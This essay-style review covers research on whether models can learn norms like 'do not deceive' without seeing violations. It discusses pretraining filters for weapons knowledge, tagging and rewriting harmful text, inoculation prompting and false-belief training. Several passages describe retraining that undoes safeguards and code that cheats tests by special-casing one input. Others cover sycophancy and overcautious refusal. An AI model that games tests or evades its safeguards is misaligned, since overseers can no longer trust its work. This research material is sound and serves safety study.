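The clerk who never accepts more than 20 dollars may turn down thousands of proper gifts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general method has the same weakness, since it may choose acts from a smaller and smaller part of what the norm permits. They asked whether a learner could avoid this.

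Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most families it cannot. Their result covers a large class of language models, including those that write by predicting one token, or fragment of text, at a time. The examples come at random from a distribution that gives every permitted string some chance of appearing. A consistent model's chance of being able to produce anything forbidden, or of merely repeating its examples, falls towards zero as it sees more of them. A model has breadth if it also becomes able to produce everything permitted. Formally, if $K$ is the set of permitted strings, $S_n$ the set of $n$ training examples, and $\mathrm{supp}(G_n)$ the set of strings that the trained model can produce, breadth requires

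$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr\left[\mathrm{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n\right] = 1.$$

A model with both consistency and breadth would produce every permitted string it had not yet seen and no forbidden ones. Anyone who could check whether the model can produce a given string could then compare what it can produce with each candidate norm and identify the true one. But Gold and Angluin showed that permitted examples are not enough to identify the true norm in most families of norms, so no such model can exist for those families. Consistency without breadth is easy by comparison. As Kalavasis and colleagues point out, a model that only ever writes "I am a language model" will never hallucinate.

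A model that learns a norm such as "do not deceive" from too narrow a range of examples will be too cautious. It might refuse to write lines for a lying character in a novel.

Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that, for any countable family, a learner can have both consistency and breadth if it sees forbidden strings as well as permitted ones. They suggest that post-training feedback may provide the forbidden strings. If so, the main benefit of seeing violations may be that the learner can make full use of what a norm permits, since it could eventually stay within the norm without seeing them.

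But a useful model does not need to produce every permitted sentence, so the theorem may overstate the practical difficulty. Karbasi and colleagues mention a result by Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) on "representative" generation, a different standard of coverage that a learner can meet for every countable family.

### Norms that people learn without seeing a violation

Young children are quick to infer norms from permitted acts. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once, with no sign that it was the correct way, objected when someone else did it differently. The children had formed an idea of a violation before they saw one. But one permitted example, together with a strong expectation that people's actions follow rules, had led them to forbid too much. Seeing more permitted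 examples could correct this mistake.

Adults also use general assumptions to fill gaps in what they have learned. Philosophers call these closure rules because they settle the cases that nobody has mentioned. In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols offers a statistical account of how people come to believe one such rule, that whatever is not expressly prohibited is permitted. The opposite rule is that whatever is not expressly permitted is prohibited. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people who had learned prohibitions tended to assume that other actions were permitted, while people who had learned permissions tended to assume that other actions were prohibited.

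A learner with a helpful teacher can reasonably infer what is forbidden from permitted examples alone. If a sign in an archive says that readers may use pencils and laptops, a visitor can infer that pens are forbidden, because the list would have little point if pens were allowed too.

Neither closure rule works well for deception. No list of permissions could include every honest sentence, so a model that forbade everything else could hardly speak. If it instead permitted everything except a list of prohibited tricks, it would allow any new trick. This is one reason for the FTC to use a general standard, which also covers methods of deception not yet invented.

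### Whether a stated rule supplies the idea of its violation

Someone who reads "Keep off the grass" knows what would break the rule, even if they have never seen anyone walk on a lawn. They know what grass is and have seen people walk elsewhere, and they can combine the two ideas. If the same is true of "do not lie", a learner could learn what a lie is without having come across one.

Permitted examples can teach every part of the traditional definition of lying. Honest mistakes show that people can have false beliefs, and fiction shows that they can say things they do not believe. In poker and magic tricks, people deliberately create false beliefs in others who have agreed to be fooled. A learner that understood this could work out what a lie would be.

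It is unclear whether a learner that relies on the rule "do not lie" is learning without violations. The rule names a kind of act and marks it as forbidden, so it is arguably a marked violation with all the details left out. The learner is also no longer relying on permitted examples alone. It is more defensible to claim that the learner does not need to see particular lies.

Even this depends on how the learner came to understand the words. People and language models learn the meaning of "lie" largely from stories, arguments and news reports about lies. If a developer removed all of these, the model might have a definition but very little sense of how to apply it. Removing accounts of people breaking the rule "Keep off the grass" would do much less harm, because ordinary text is full of grass and walking.

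### Refusals before post-training

Some language models refuse harmful requests before post-training teaches them to. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that base models, which have had no post-training, refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Post-trained chat models refused 90% and 3%, respectively.

Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers took a pattern of activations associated with refusal from the chat model and used it to make the base model refuse or stop it from refusing.

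These base models may have learned to refuse from examples of ChatGPT's refusals in their web training data. This can't explain the refusals of an older model, LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it may explain part of the behaviour of newer models. A comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* suggests that ChatGPT's outputs and developers' filtering of the pretraining data may together account for much of the eloquence of their refusals.

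These refusals are evidence that a model can learn to turn down harmful requests without examples chosen for that purpose, but not that it can do so from permitted examples alone. Ordinary web text contains many accounts of crimes and frauds, and of people condemning them and refusing to take part, so the base models had probably already seen many violations, some marked as wrong and some not.

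## The case for filtering violations out of pretraining data

If a language model reads thousands of fraudulent letters to investors in pretraining, it will be able to write another one. Post-training can teach it to refuse requests for such letters, but the model keeps the ability, and a user may find a way around the refusal. If the model had never learned how the fraud works, it could not reveal this even to a user who got around the refusal.

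The main experiments on this argument concern weapons rather than fraud. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and screens their inputs and outputs with classifiers, but acknowledges that these measures leave the dangerous knowledge in the underlying model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) points out that this knowledge is difficult to remove later because existing methods often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities.

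The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen every request, but nobody can enforce screening once the weights are public. Attackers can also retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that several hundred steps of further training or fewer, each a small update to the model's weights, can undo existing safeguards.

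### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon. It has two stages.

The first is a list of keywords, technical terms that the researchers extracted with a language model from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document in the training data with fewer than two of these terms stays in without further checks. More than 91% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

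The second stage is a classifier that estimates the probability that each remaining document is about the target subject. The filter removes the document if this estimate is above a chosen threshold. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including papers on the target subject, general biology papers and ordinary text.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with three sentences, simplified so that one keyword triggers the second stage. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no keyword and stays in the training data. "Cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens" contains one, so it goes to the classifier, which lets it through. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen also goes to the classifier, which rejects it.

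A keyword search takes so little computation that it can be run on hundreds of millions of documents. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list matched 98% of those on the target subject, but about half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The classifier can correct many of these mistakes, and running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model.

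The threshold determines which kind of mistake is more common. The researchers set it at about 0.01, so the filter could remove a document even if the classifier rated it as probably harmless. A higher threshold would have kept more harmless text but also more of the text they wanted to remove.

The filter keeps dangerous text away from the language model, but its classifier has to learn from labelled examples of that text. A developer who used this method to filter out fraud would still need to train the classifier on examples of fraud.

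### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology

To test the filter, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of 50 billion with more scientific text. One model's data was unfiltered. For another, a "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of those in pretraining and 9.36% of those in the final stage. A "weak" filter also used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same total.

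The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. In one version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, so it could not guess by comparing them. The unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%, about what guessing would achieve. When the models could see all four answers, filtering reduced the score only from 43% to 35%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

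Next, the researchers simulated attacks by retraining the models on scientific papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards had withstood. An attacker could obtain enough computing power, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Suitable text might be harder to obtain, particularly for knowledge more dangerous than the stand-in used here.

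A second test gives more direct evidence that post-training can hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when they represent the target subject. They then trained both sets of models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models could soon answer questions about dangerous biology again. The articles are unlikely to have taught them this, so they had probably kept the knowledge. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores.

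Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but even together they failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer removed. A user could also explain a Ponzi scheme to a model that had never read about one, and then ask it to write the letter to investors.

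### Anthropic's experiment on weapons text

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained both models in each pair on the same number of documents, so any difference between them was not due to the amount of text.

On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, the researchers measured how much of the advantage over guessing had disappeared:

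$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%.$$

About two thirds of the advantage therefore remained. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, code or prose. The results for mathematics were noisier. Filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others, but it caused no significant loss at the threshold the researchers chose.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to tell in advance whether a filter will work. The most accurate classifier the researchers tried was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it to check what a smaller classifier had flagged. This combination worked less well than the smaller classifier alone, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues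 suggest that real documents differed from the test documents, which language models had written.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist would both get a model that knows little about dangerous pathogens. Developers can filter more precisely by removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, which preserved more harmless knowledge in the experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

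### What developers filter now

Developers of leading models filter their pretraining data, but they publish few details. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to keep harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model, according to a company document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a report on a model released in June 2026, mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but not what the classifiers looked for.

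According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text for Beam, its open-weight model with about 501 billion parameters. It left filters for individual harms to future models.

Reflection relied on post-training to teach Beam how to handle harmful requests. It showed the model harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, and rewarded it for refusing or answering as appropriate. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These results don't show whether more filtering would have helped, because Reflection reports no comparison with a version of Beam trained on more heavily filtered data.

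Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. They found eight ways of filtering out harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and human review. Some earlier developers released their filtering code or data, but recent reports usually describe the filters only in general terms. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell how much text about fraud or deception a developer has removed.

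### What filters remove by mistake

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament. The article mentioned that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut the tournament short. Losing it would make little difference to a model, but some filters' mistakes affect certain groups of people more than others.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of English web pages and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from postcolonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Two of the three toxicity classifiers also removed noticeably more mentions of women, although they removed fewer mentions overall. Quality filters, which remove pages that look unlike a reference collection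 such as Wikipedia, removed a larger share of mentions of men.

A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covered four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of finished models. In this audit, the same list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates are so high because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about transgender people drawn from the web as a whole.

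Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences from this audit, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often on a random sample. The students' judgments still show that filters remove some useful text. For example, one toxicity classifier flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin, which a student wanted to keep because people with warts might need the information.

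The evidence that pretraining filters remove political opinions is weaker. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because the sentences expressed political viewpoints. The example Stranisci and colleagues give is a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the pretraining filters did.

Filtering might also reduce a model's general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training could learn something useful even from text that quality filters would reject. The paper studied low-quality text rather than dangerous text, but a developer with plenty of computing power and too little data may lose some useful information with every document it removes.

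Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, tries to put a limit on this cost. Let $H$ be the set of harmful documents, $U$ the set of useful ones, and $B$ the set of those that are both. If a filter removes a fraction $S$ of the harmful documents, Young argues that the fraction of useful documents lost is at most

$$S \cdot \frac{|B|}{|U|}.$$

This is correct if the filter removes only harmful documents and is as likely to remove the useful ones as the others. But it is not a limit on the worst case, as Young intends it to be. Suppose there are 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, of which 10 are also useful. If a filter removes 10 harmful documents, the formula gives a loss of at most one useful document, but the filter could remove all 10 that are also useful. The formula also leaves out harmless documents removed by mistake, such as the basketball article.

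Still, Young is right that filtering does less damage when few harmful documents are useful. That may be true of detailed instructions for making weapons, but it is much less true of text about deception, which includes court rulings, consumer warnings, histories and many novels.

### From dangerous facts to norms

In the experiments on weapons, the researchers wanted the filtered models to get answers wrong. But for a norm such as "do not deceive", a developer wants the model to recognise violations and avoid committing them. If filtering leaves a model unable to tell that a letter to investors is fraudulent, it has made the model less safe in at least one respect. Neither experiment tested whether filtering changed a model's ability to recognise violations or its tendency to commit them.

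The argument that a model can't reveal what it never learned works better for facts than for deception. A model that has read nothing about a pathogen can't easily work out how to grow it, but deceiving people often requires no special knowledge. For example, a model that knows calcium is lost in making Kraft's cheese slices can deceive a customer by not mentioning the loss. Filtering might still make a model less inclined to deceive. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues propose removing text that describes or encourages misconduct by AI systems, but they did not test the idea.

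If the developer wanted to keep marked violations, a filter for deception would also have to distinguish them from bare ones. The phrase "guaranteed returns" might appear in a fraudulent letter, a regulator's warning about such letters and a judge's explanation of why one was illegal. A keyword filter would treat all three alike. A classifier could do better, but only if its developers trained it to consider how a document presents fraud as well as whether it mentions it.

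Young proposes a method that depends even more on recognising harmful text. A developer would train a model on filtered text, use that model to filter the text again, and repeat. If each round removed a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful text, only $(1-p)^n$ of it would be left after $n$ rounds. But a model trained on cleaner text might be worse at recognising what to remove. Young acknowledges that nobody has established whether models need training on harmful text to recognise it, but expects that overtly harmful text would stand out to a model trained only on clean text. That may be true of racist abuse, but it is less likely to be true of Kraft's sentence about milk, which was literally true.

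## The case for showing violations marked as violations

In Book III of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare doctors with judges. Doctors might become more skilled by catching many diseases themselves, because they heal with the mind, which a sick body does not harm. A judge, however, judges minds with the mind, so a judge who had practised injustice would be judging with a damaged one. The good judge learns about injustice late in life, through long study of it in other people. Socrates admits that this leaves good people easy to cheat when they are young, because they find nothing in themselves that resembles the people cheating them.

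An AI developer can take a similar approach by keeping violations in the training data but marking each one as wrong. The model would then read the fraudulent letter to investors along with an explanation of how the fraud works. This should make the model better at recognising fraud than filtering would, while giving it less reason to treat fraud as normal than raw web text does. The approach also fits the learning theory, since the violations in the theorems of Gold and of Karbasi and colleagues come with labels.

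All of this assumes that a model learns the mark along with the content. A model trained on a letter introduced with "The following letter is a fraud" might learn to write such letters but learn little from the warning.

### Tagging text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried one of the simplest ways to mark violations. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the pretraining data for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model trained on all the sentences. To generate text, they prompted it with the good tag.

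An untagged model learns to reproduce the whole mixture of good and bad text. If $x$ is a sentence, the probability it learns is

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad}).$$

If 4% of the sentences in a language model's training data are toxic, about 4% of the sentences it writes will be too. Tagging each training sentence as good or bad lets the model learn $p(x \mid \text{good})$ and $p(x \mid \text{bad})$ separately, and researchers then sample only from the first. The model can still learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from the toxic sentences.

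The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters. Tagging cut the average toxicity score of their output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was competitive with tagging and did better on another task, writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. But on that task and a third, avoiding personal information such as names and addresses, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method.

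Starting the feedback early helped. On the personal-information task, the model trained with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, where lower is better. When Korbak and colleagues introduced this kind of feedback halfway through training, the best score was 0.0018, and when they waited until the last tenth, it was 0.0023.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia put plain English sentences such as "This is a toxic post" before many of the toxic passages in the data, and similar sentences before many of the harmless ones. They then gave models of up to 1.3 billion parameters the beginnings of sentences and had them write 25 continuations of each. The marks reduced the chance that at least one continuation was toxic by about 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. The models trained on marked data were also slightly better at detecting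 offensive text.

Most of the 61% depended on putting a sentence that promised harmless text before the prompt. The marks had made it possible to steer the model with such a sentence, but someone still had to add it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the sentence out or replace it with one that promises harmful text.

### Rewriting harmful text to explain the harm

A tag marks a text as bad but gives no reason. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined tags with explanations. They first scored web text for harm from 0, the safest, to 5. They used the higher of two classifiers' scores, so a text got a 0 only if both classifiers rated it completely safe.

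A small language model rewrote harmful text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm, a method called recontextualisation. The rewrites took the form of podcasts, classroom lectures and other formats, and came to about 100 billion tokens. One original was a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page said that two of the Black victims were still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connects them with racism.

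The rewriting can lose or distort facts. The published part of this conversation doesn't mention Duluth or 1920. The child also describes people hanging from trees, which are not in the original, and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

The researchers turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They had a language model rewrite these dialogues as educational articles, which they call moral education. They also scattered a special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" through each harmful passage, at about 5% of positions.

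The tag also lets the developer steer the finished model by using its ability to recognise harmful text. In a procedure called Safe Beam Search, the model drafts several continuations at once. At each step, the program checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next, and discards the half of the drafts where that probability is highest.

Maini and colleagues tested these measures on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They gave all the models the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. Next, they trained the models on school mathematics problems. This training contains nothing harmful, but it can weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the model with the full set of measures.

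### What each measure contributed

The researchers also added the measures one at a time, and again tested the models after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
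| The same, plus tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But all the models saw harmful requests and refusals in post-training, so the result suggests that these later examples were less effective, or easier to undo, when the model had not seen anything similar in pretraining. This would follow from the argument about knowing what to refuse.

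The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked well. *Deep Ignorance* measured what models knew about one dangerous subject, while Maini and colleagues measured whether their models complied with many kinds of requests. The filters were also very different. Maini and colleagues kept only text with a score of 0, which removed everything that either classifier rated as even slightly risky, probably including many news reports, histories and warnings. The filtered model may therefore have lost more marked violations than bare ones.

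It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from marking. The closest comparison is between raw web text, at 38.8%, and safe text with rewritten violations, at 33.6%, but the rewritten data also left out the most harmful material. The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by a further 8.5 points, but they are direct practice for the test. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, although its gain of 5.1 points was the smallest of the four. There may have been less left to improve because it was added last. None of these comparisons includes a model trained on the same amount of new synthetic text about something harmless.

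Tags seem to have helped most, if they were used in pretraining. When the researchers tagged harmful text only in post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, nearly four times as many as when the tags were used in pretraining.

Training on rewritten text, refusals and moral education did little harm to general ability. The model trained this way averaged 42.9% across nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text. However, the rewritten text did not clearly preserve facts that filtering would have removed. The model trained only on the safest text scored 34.6% on a trivia test, and adding rewritten text lowered the score to 33.0%.

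### When to introduce marked violations

Plato's judge learns about injustice late, after forming a good character. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and tags. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One group received the marked violations from the start, another after 20% of pretraining and another after 60%. The two later groups trained only on text rated as safe until then, and a fourth group did so throughout.

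When the models wrote in the ordinary way, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and those that never saw marked violations were the least safe. This supports the earlier finding about filtering, although both results come from largely the same research team and data. After further training on mathematics, the models that started at 20% did best.

Safe Beam Search generally worked better with models that had seen the tag from the start of pretraining. It relies on the model predicting the tag accurately, and these models had more practice at that. Probes could also separate harmful text from safe text more easily in these models. Yet recognising harm more clearly did not by itself make them less likely to produce it, since they were not the safest when they wrote without Safe Beam Search.

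Models that started earlier also saw more marked text, so the experiment did not vary timing alone. But the amount of marked text can't fully explain the results, because the models that saw the most were not always the safest. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a basic grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow cues from the marked examples.

Their trivia results are more favourable to rewriting than the earlier ones. Models given rewritten text from the start scored 12.7%, against 6.0% for those trained only on safe text. Whether rewriting preserves useful knowledge may therefore depend on details that neither study isolated.

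### Asking for the bad behaviour

Training examples can teach something useful and something bad at once. Suppose a set of programming solutions is written in good Python, but each one cheats by returning the right answer for a single test case and fails on every other input. A model trained on these solutions will learn to cheat.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reduced this effect by changing the training questions but not the solutions. They added a request for code that passes only the test provided. When the trained model was then given questions without this request, it cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary questions. The method also reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes and to write abusive replies.

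Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simpler demonstration in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

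Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the answers are. Training reduces the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's text. Suppose a model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001 after an ordinary question and 0.99 after an instruction to speak it. The loss from the choice of language is about 6.9 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. With the instruction, the model has almost nothing left to learn about speaking Spanish, so training hardly changes its general tendency to speak it. The model still learns to write in capitals because they remain surprising.

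To test this explanation, the researchers taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. In another test, telling the model only that it writes code for users did not work, while mentioning subtle errors in the code did.

The explanation does not cover every result. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, none of the prompts made the base model cheat before training, but some still worked well as inoculations. In their other experiments, prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

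This could make the method harder to use on a model that already behaves well. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), such prompts often fail to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Small changes in wording also matter. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later flattery much more than telling it to "respond" that way.

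An inoculation prompt is an unusual kind of mark because it presents the violation as something the user wanted. A user who asks for cheating code might seem to approve of cheating, unlike a regulator, who condemns a fraud while explaining it. But the user's request and the regulator's explanation both give the model a way to account for the violation that doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

The prompts do not remove the behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts could still bring out broad misconduct in an inoculated model, including a bare statement that it writes insecure code. Like the good and bad tags, inoculation mainly changes what the model does by default.

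Wichers and colleagues also outline a version for reinforcement learning, which they did not test in that paper. The model would answer an ordinary question and receive a score. The developer would then train it on that answer as if the question had asked for cheating. If cheating had earned the answer a high score, this training would mainly strengthen the model's habit of cheating on request.

### Whether models learn the mark

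The most direct test of whether models heed warnings comes from research on false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents built around one false claim, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). Afterwards the model often used the false claim in tasks such as writing a recipe, and often defended it in arguments.

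The researchers then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones.

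The model could understand the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But in training it either didn't use this ability or absorbed the claims anyway. It also made little difference whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

One kind of mark did work. The researchers put the false claims into conversations, with an instruction saying that the claims were false but the model must pretend to believe them. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer held the false belief. This resembles inoculation, since the instruction gives the model a reason to make the false statements, and that reason is absent in ordinary use. A similar instruction in documents weakened the belief but did not prevent it.

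Surprise can't fully explain the difference. The longer warning described the false story before the model read the document, which should have made the text less surprising. The model still came to believe plausible claims.

These findings cast doubt on the idea that putting a sentence of disapproval at the top of a harmful document makes it safe. Models can also mishandle a "not" in the prompt itself. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases on their test. For instance, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

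The experiments with tags measure something different, though they seem to support the opposite conclusion. Models clearly can learn marks, since Safe Beam Search works only if the model has learned which text the tag goes with. But a model can recognise a mark and still absorb the content the mark was meant to discredit, as happened with the false documents. In the Nvidia experiment, too, the marks had most of their effect when the researchers used one in the prompt.

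A false claim about cakes also differs from a norm violation. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model came to believe a statement, but a model could believe a warning about fraud and still learn from it how to commit fraud. They also trained on thousands of documents supporting the same claim, whereas in ordinary pretraining a marked violation would appear among far more text about other things.

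Marks may work better when they are close to what they mark. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. Maini and colleagues went further. They had a model rewrite harmful text and told it to make each sentence safe even when read alone, so a reader who missed the warning at the top would find no harmful sentence further down.

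This rule works better for slurs and false statements than for deception. Kraft's sentence about milk is harmless on its own. A rewritten version would therefore have to keep the sentence together with the facts that made the advertisement misleading, and the model would have to learn how the sentence relates to those facts.

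## How people learn the limits of a rule

Language models can absorb a falsehood even when it comes with a warning that it is false. People have a different difficulty with violations marked as such, because they tend to learn less from examples outside a category than from examples inside it.

In a typical concept-learning experiment, participants see a series of examples, learn whether each one belongs to a hidden category, and try to work out what defines it. Hovland and Weiss (1953), in *Transmission of Information Concerning Concepts Through Positive and Negative Instances*, used series made up of only members, only non-members, or both, each with enough information to identify the category. Participants succeeded most often when every example was a member and least often when none was, though some did identify the category from non-members alone.

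### Which categories people can learn from members alone

Outside such balanced experiments, a non-member also often contains less information. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Bruner, Goodnow and Austin used 81 cards that varied in four features. Each card showed one, two or three crosses, circles or squares, in red, green or black, surrounded by one, two or three borders.

Suppose the category is a combination of features, such as "red circles". For each of the four features, it may require one of the three values or allow any of them, which gives $4^4 - 1 = 255$ possible categories, excluding the one that admits every card. If a card with two red circles and one border belongs, the category can require only values that this card has, so $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possibilities remain. If the card does not belong, only those 15 are ruled out, and 240 remain.

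A learner can find this kind of category from members alone by keeping only the features that all of them share. The learner starts with a narrow category and widens it only when a new member doesn't fit. For example, if the first member has one border and the next has two, the learner can conclude that the number of borders doesn't matter.

Looking for what members have in common works much less well for a category such as "red or a circle", whose members may have nothing in common. Suppose a red square and a green circle both belong. If only color and shape matter, the rule could be "red or green", "red or a circle", "square or green" or "square or a circle". Learning that a green square does not belong rules out all but "red or a circle". Bruner and colleagues found that people had great trouble with such categories, partly because they kept looking for what the members had in common and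 neglected the non-members.

Norms often require a permitted act to meet several conditions at once, so an act that fails any one of them is forbidden. In an honest sale, for example, the goods exist, the seller owns them and the price is the one advertised. A fraudulent sale may fail on any of these points, so two frauds may have little in common. This makes the norm easier to learn from honest sales, as long as the learner notices the right features. The honest sales a learner has seen might also share irrelevant features, such as taking place in a shop, which the learner could mistake for requirements until they see an honest sale without them.

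### Why near misses help

Some non-members are much more useful than others. Suppose the card with two red circles and one border has left 15 possible categories, and the learner then sees the same card with green circles instead of red. If the new card doesn't belong, colour matters and only the 8 categories that require red remain; if it does, the other 7 remain. Either answer removes about half the possibilities because the two cards differ in only one respect.

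Patrick Winston built a computer program that learned in this way, which he described in *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* (1970). It learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks, starting with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across them. Winston then gave it a near miss in which the uprights touched, and it inferred that they must not touch. When the top block lay on the ground, it inferred that the uprights must support it. From another arch with a wedge on top, it learned that the top piece did not have to be a brick.

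If the program had been given only arches, the uprights would have been apart in every example, but no example would have shown directly whether they had to be. A learner could treat this regularity as evidence, but would need many examples to be confident. The near miss showed in one step that the gap was required, because a teacher had chosen it for that purpose. If the uprights had touched and the top block had also been on the ground, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

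### Rules against causing and rules against allowing

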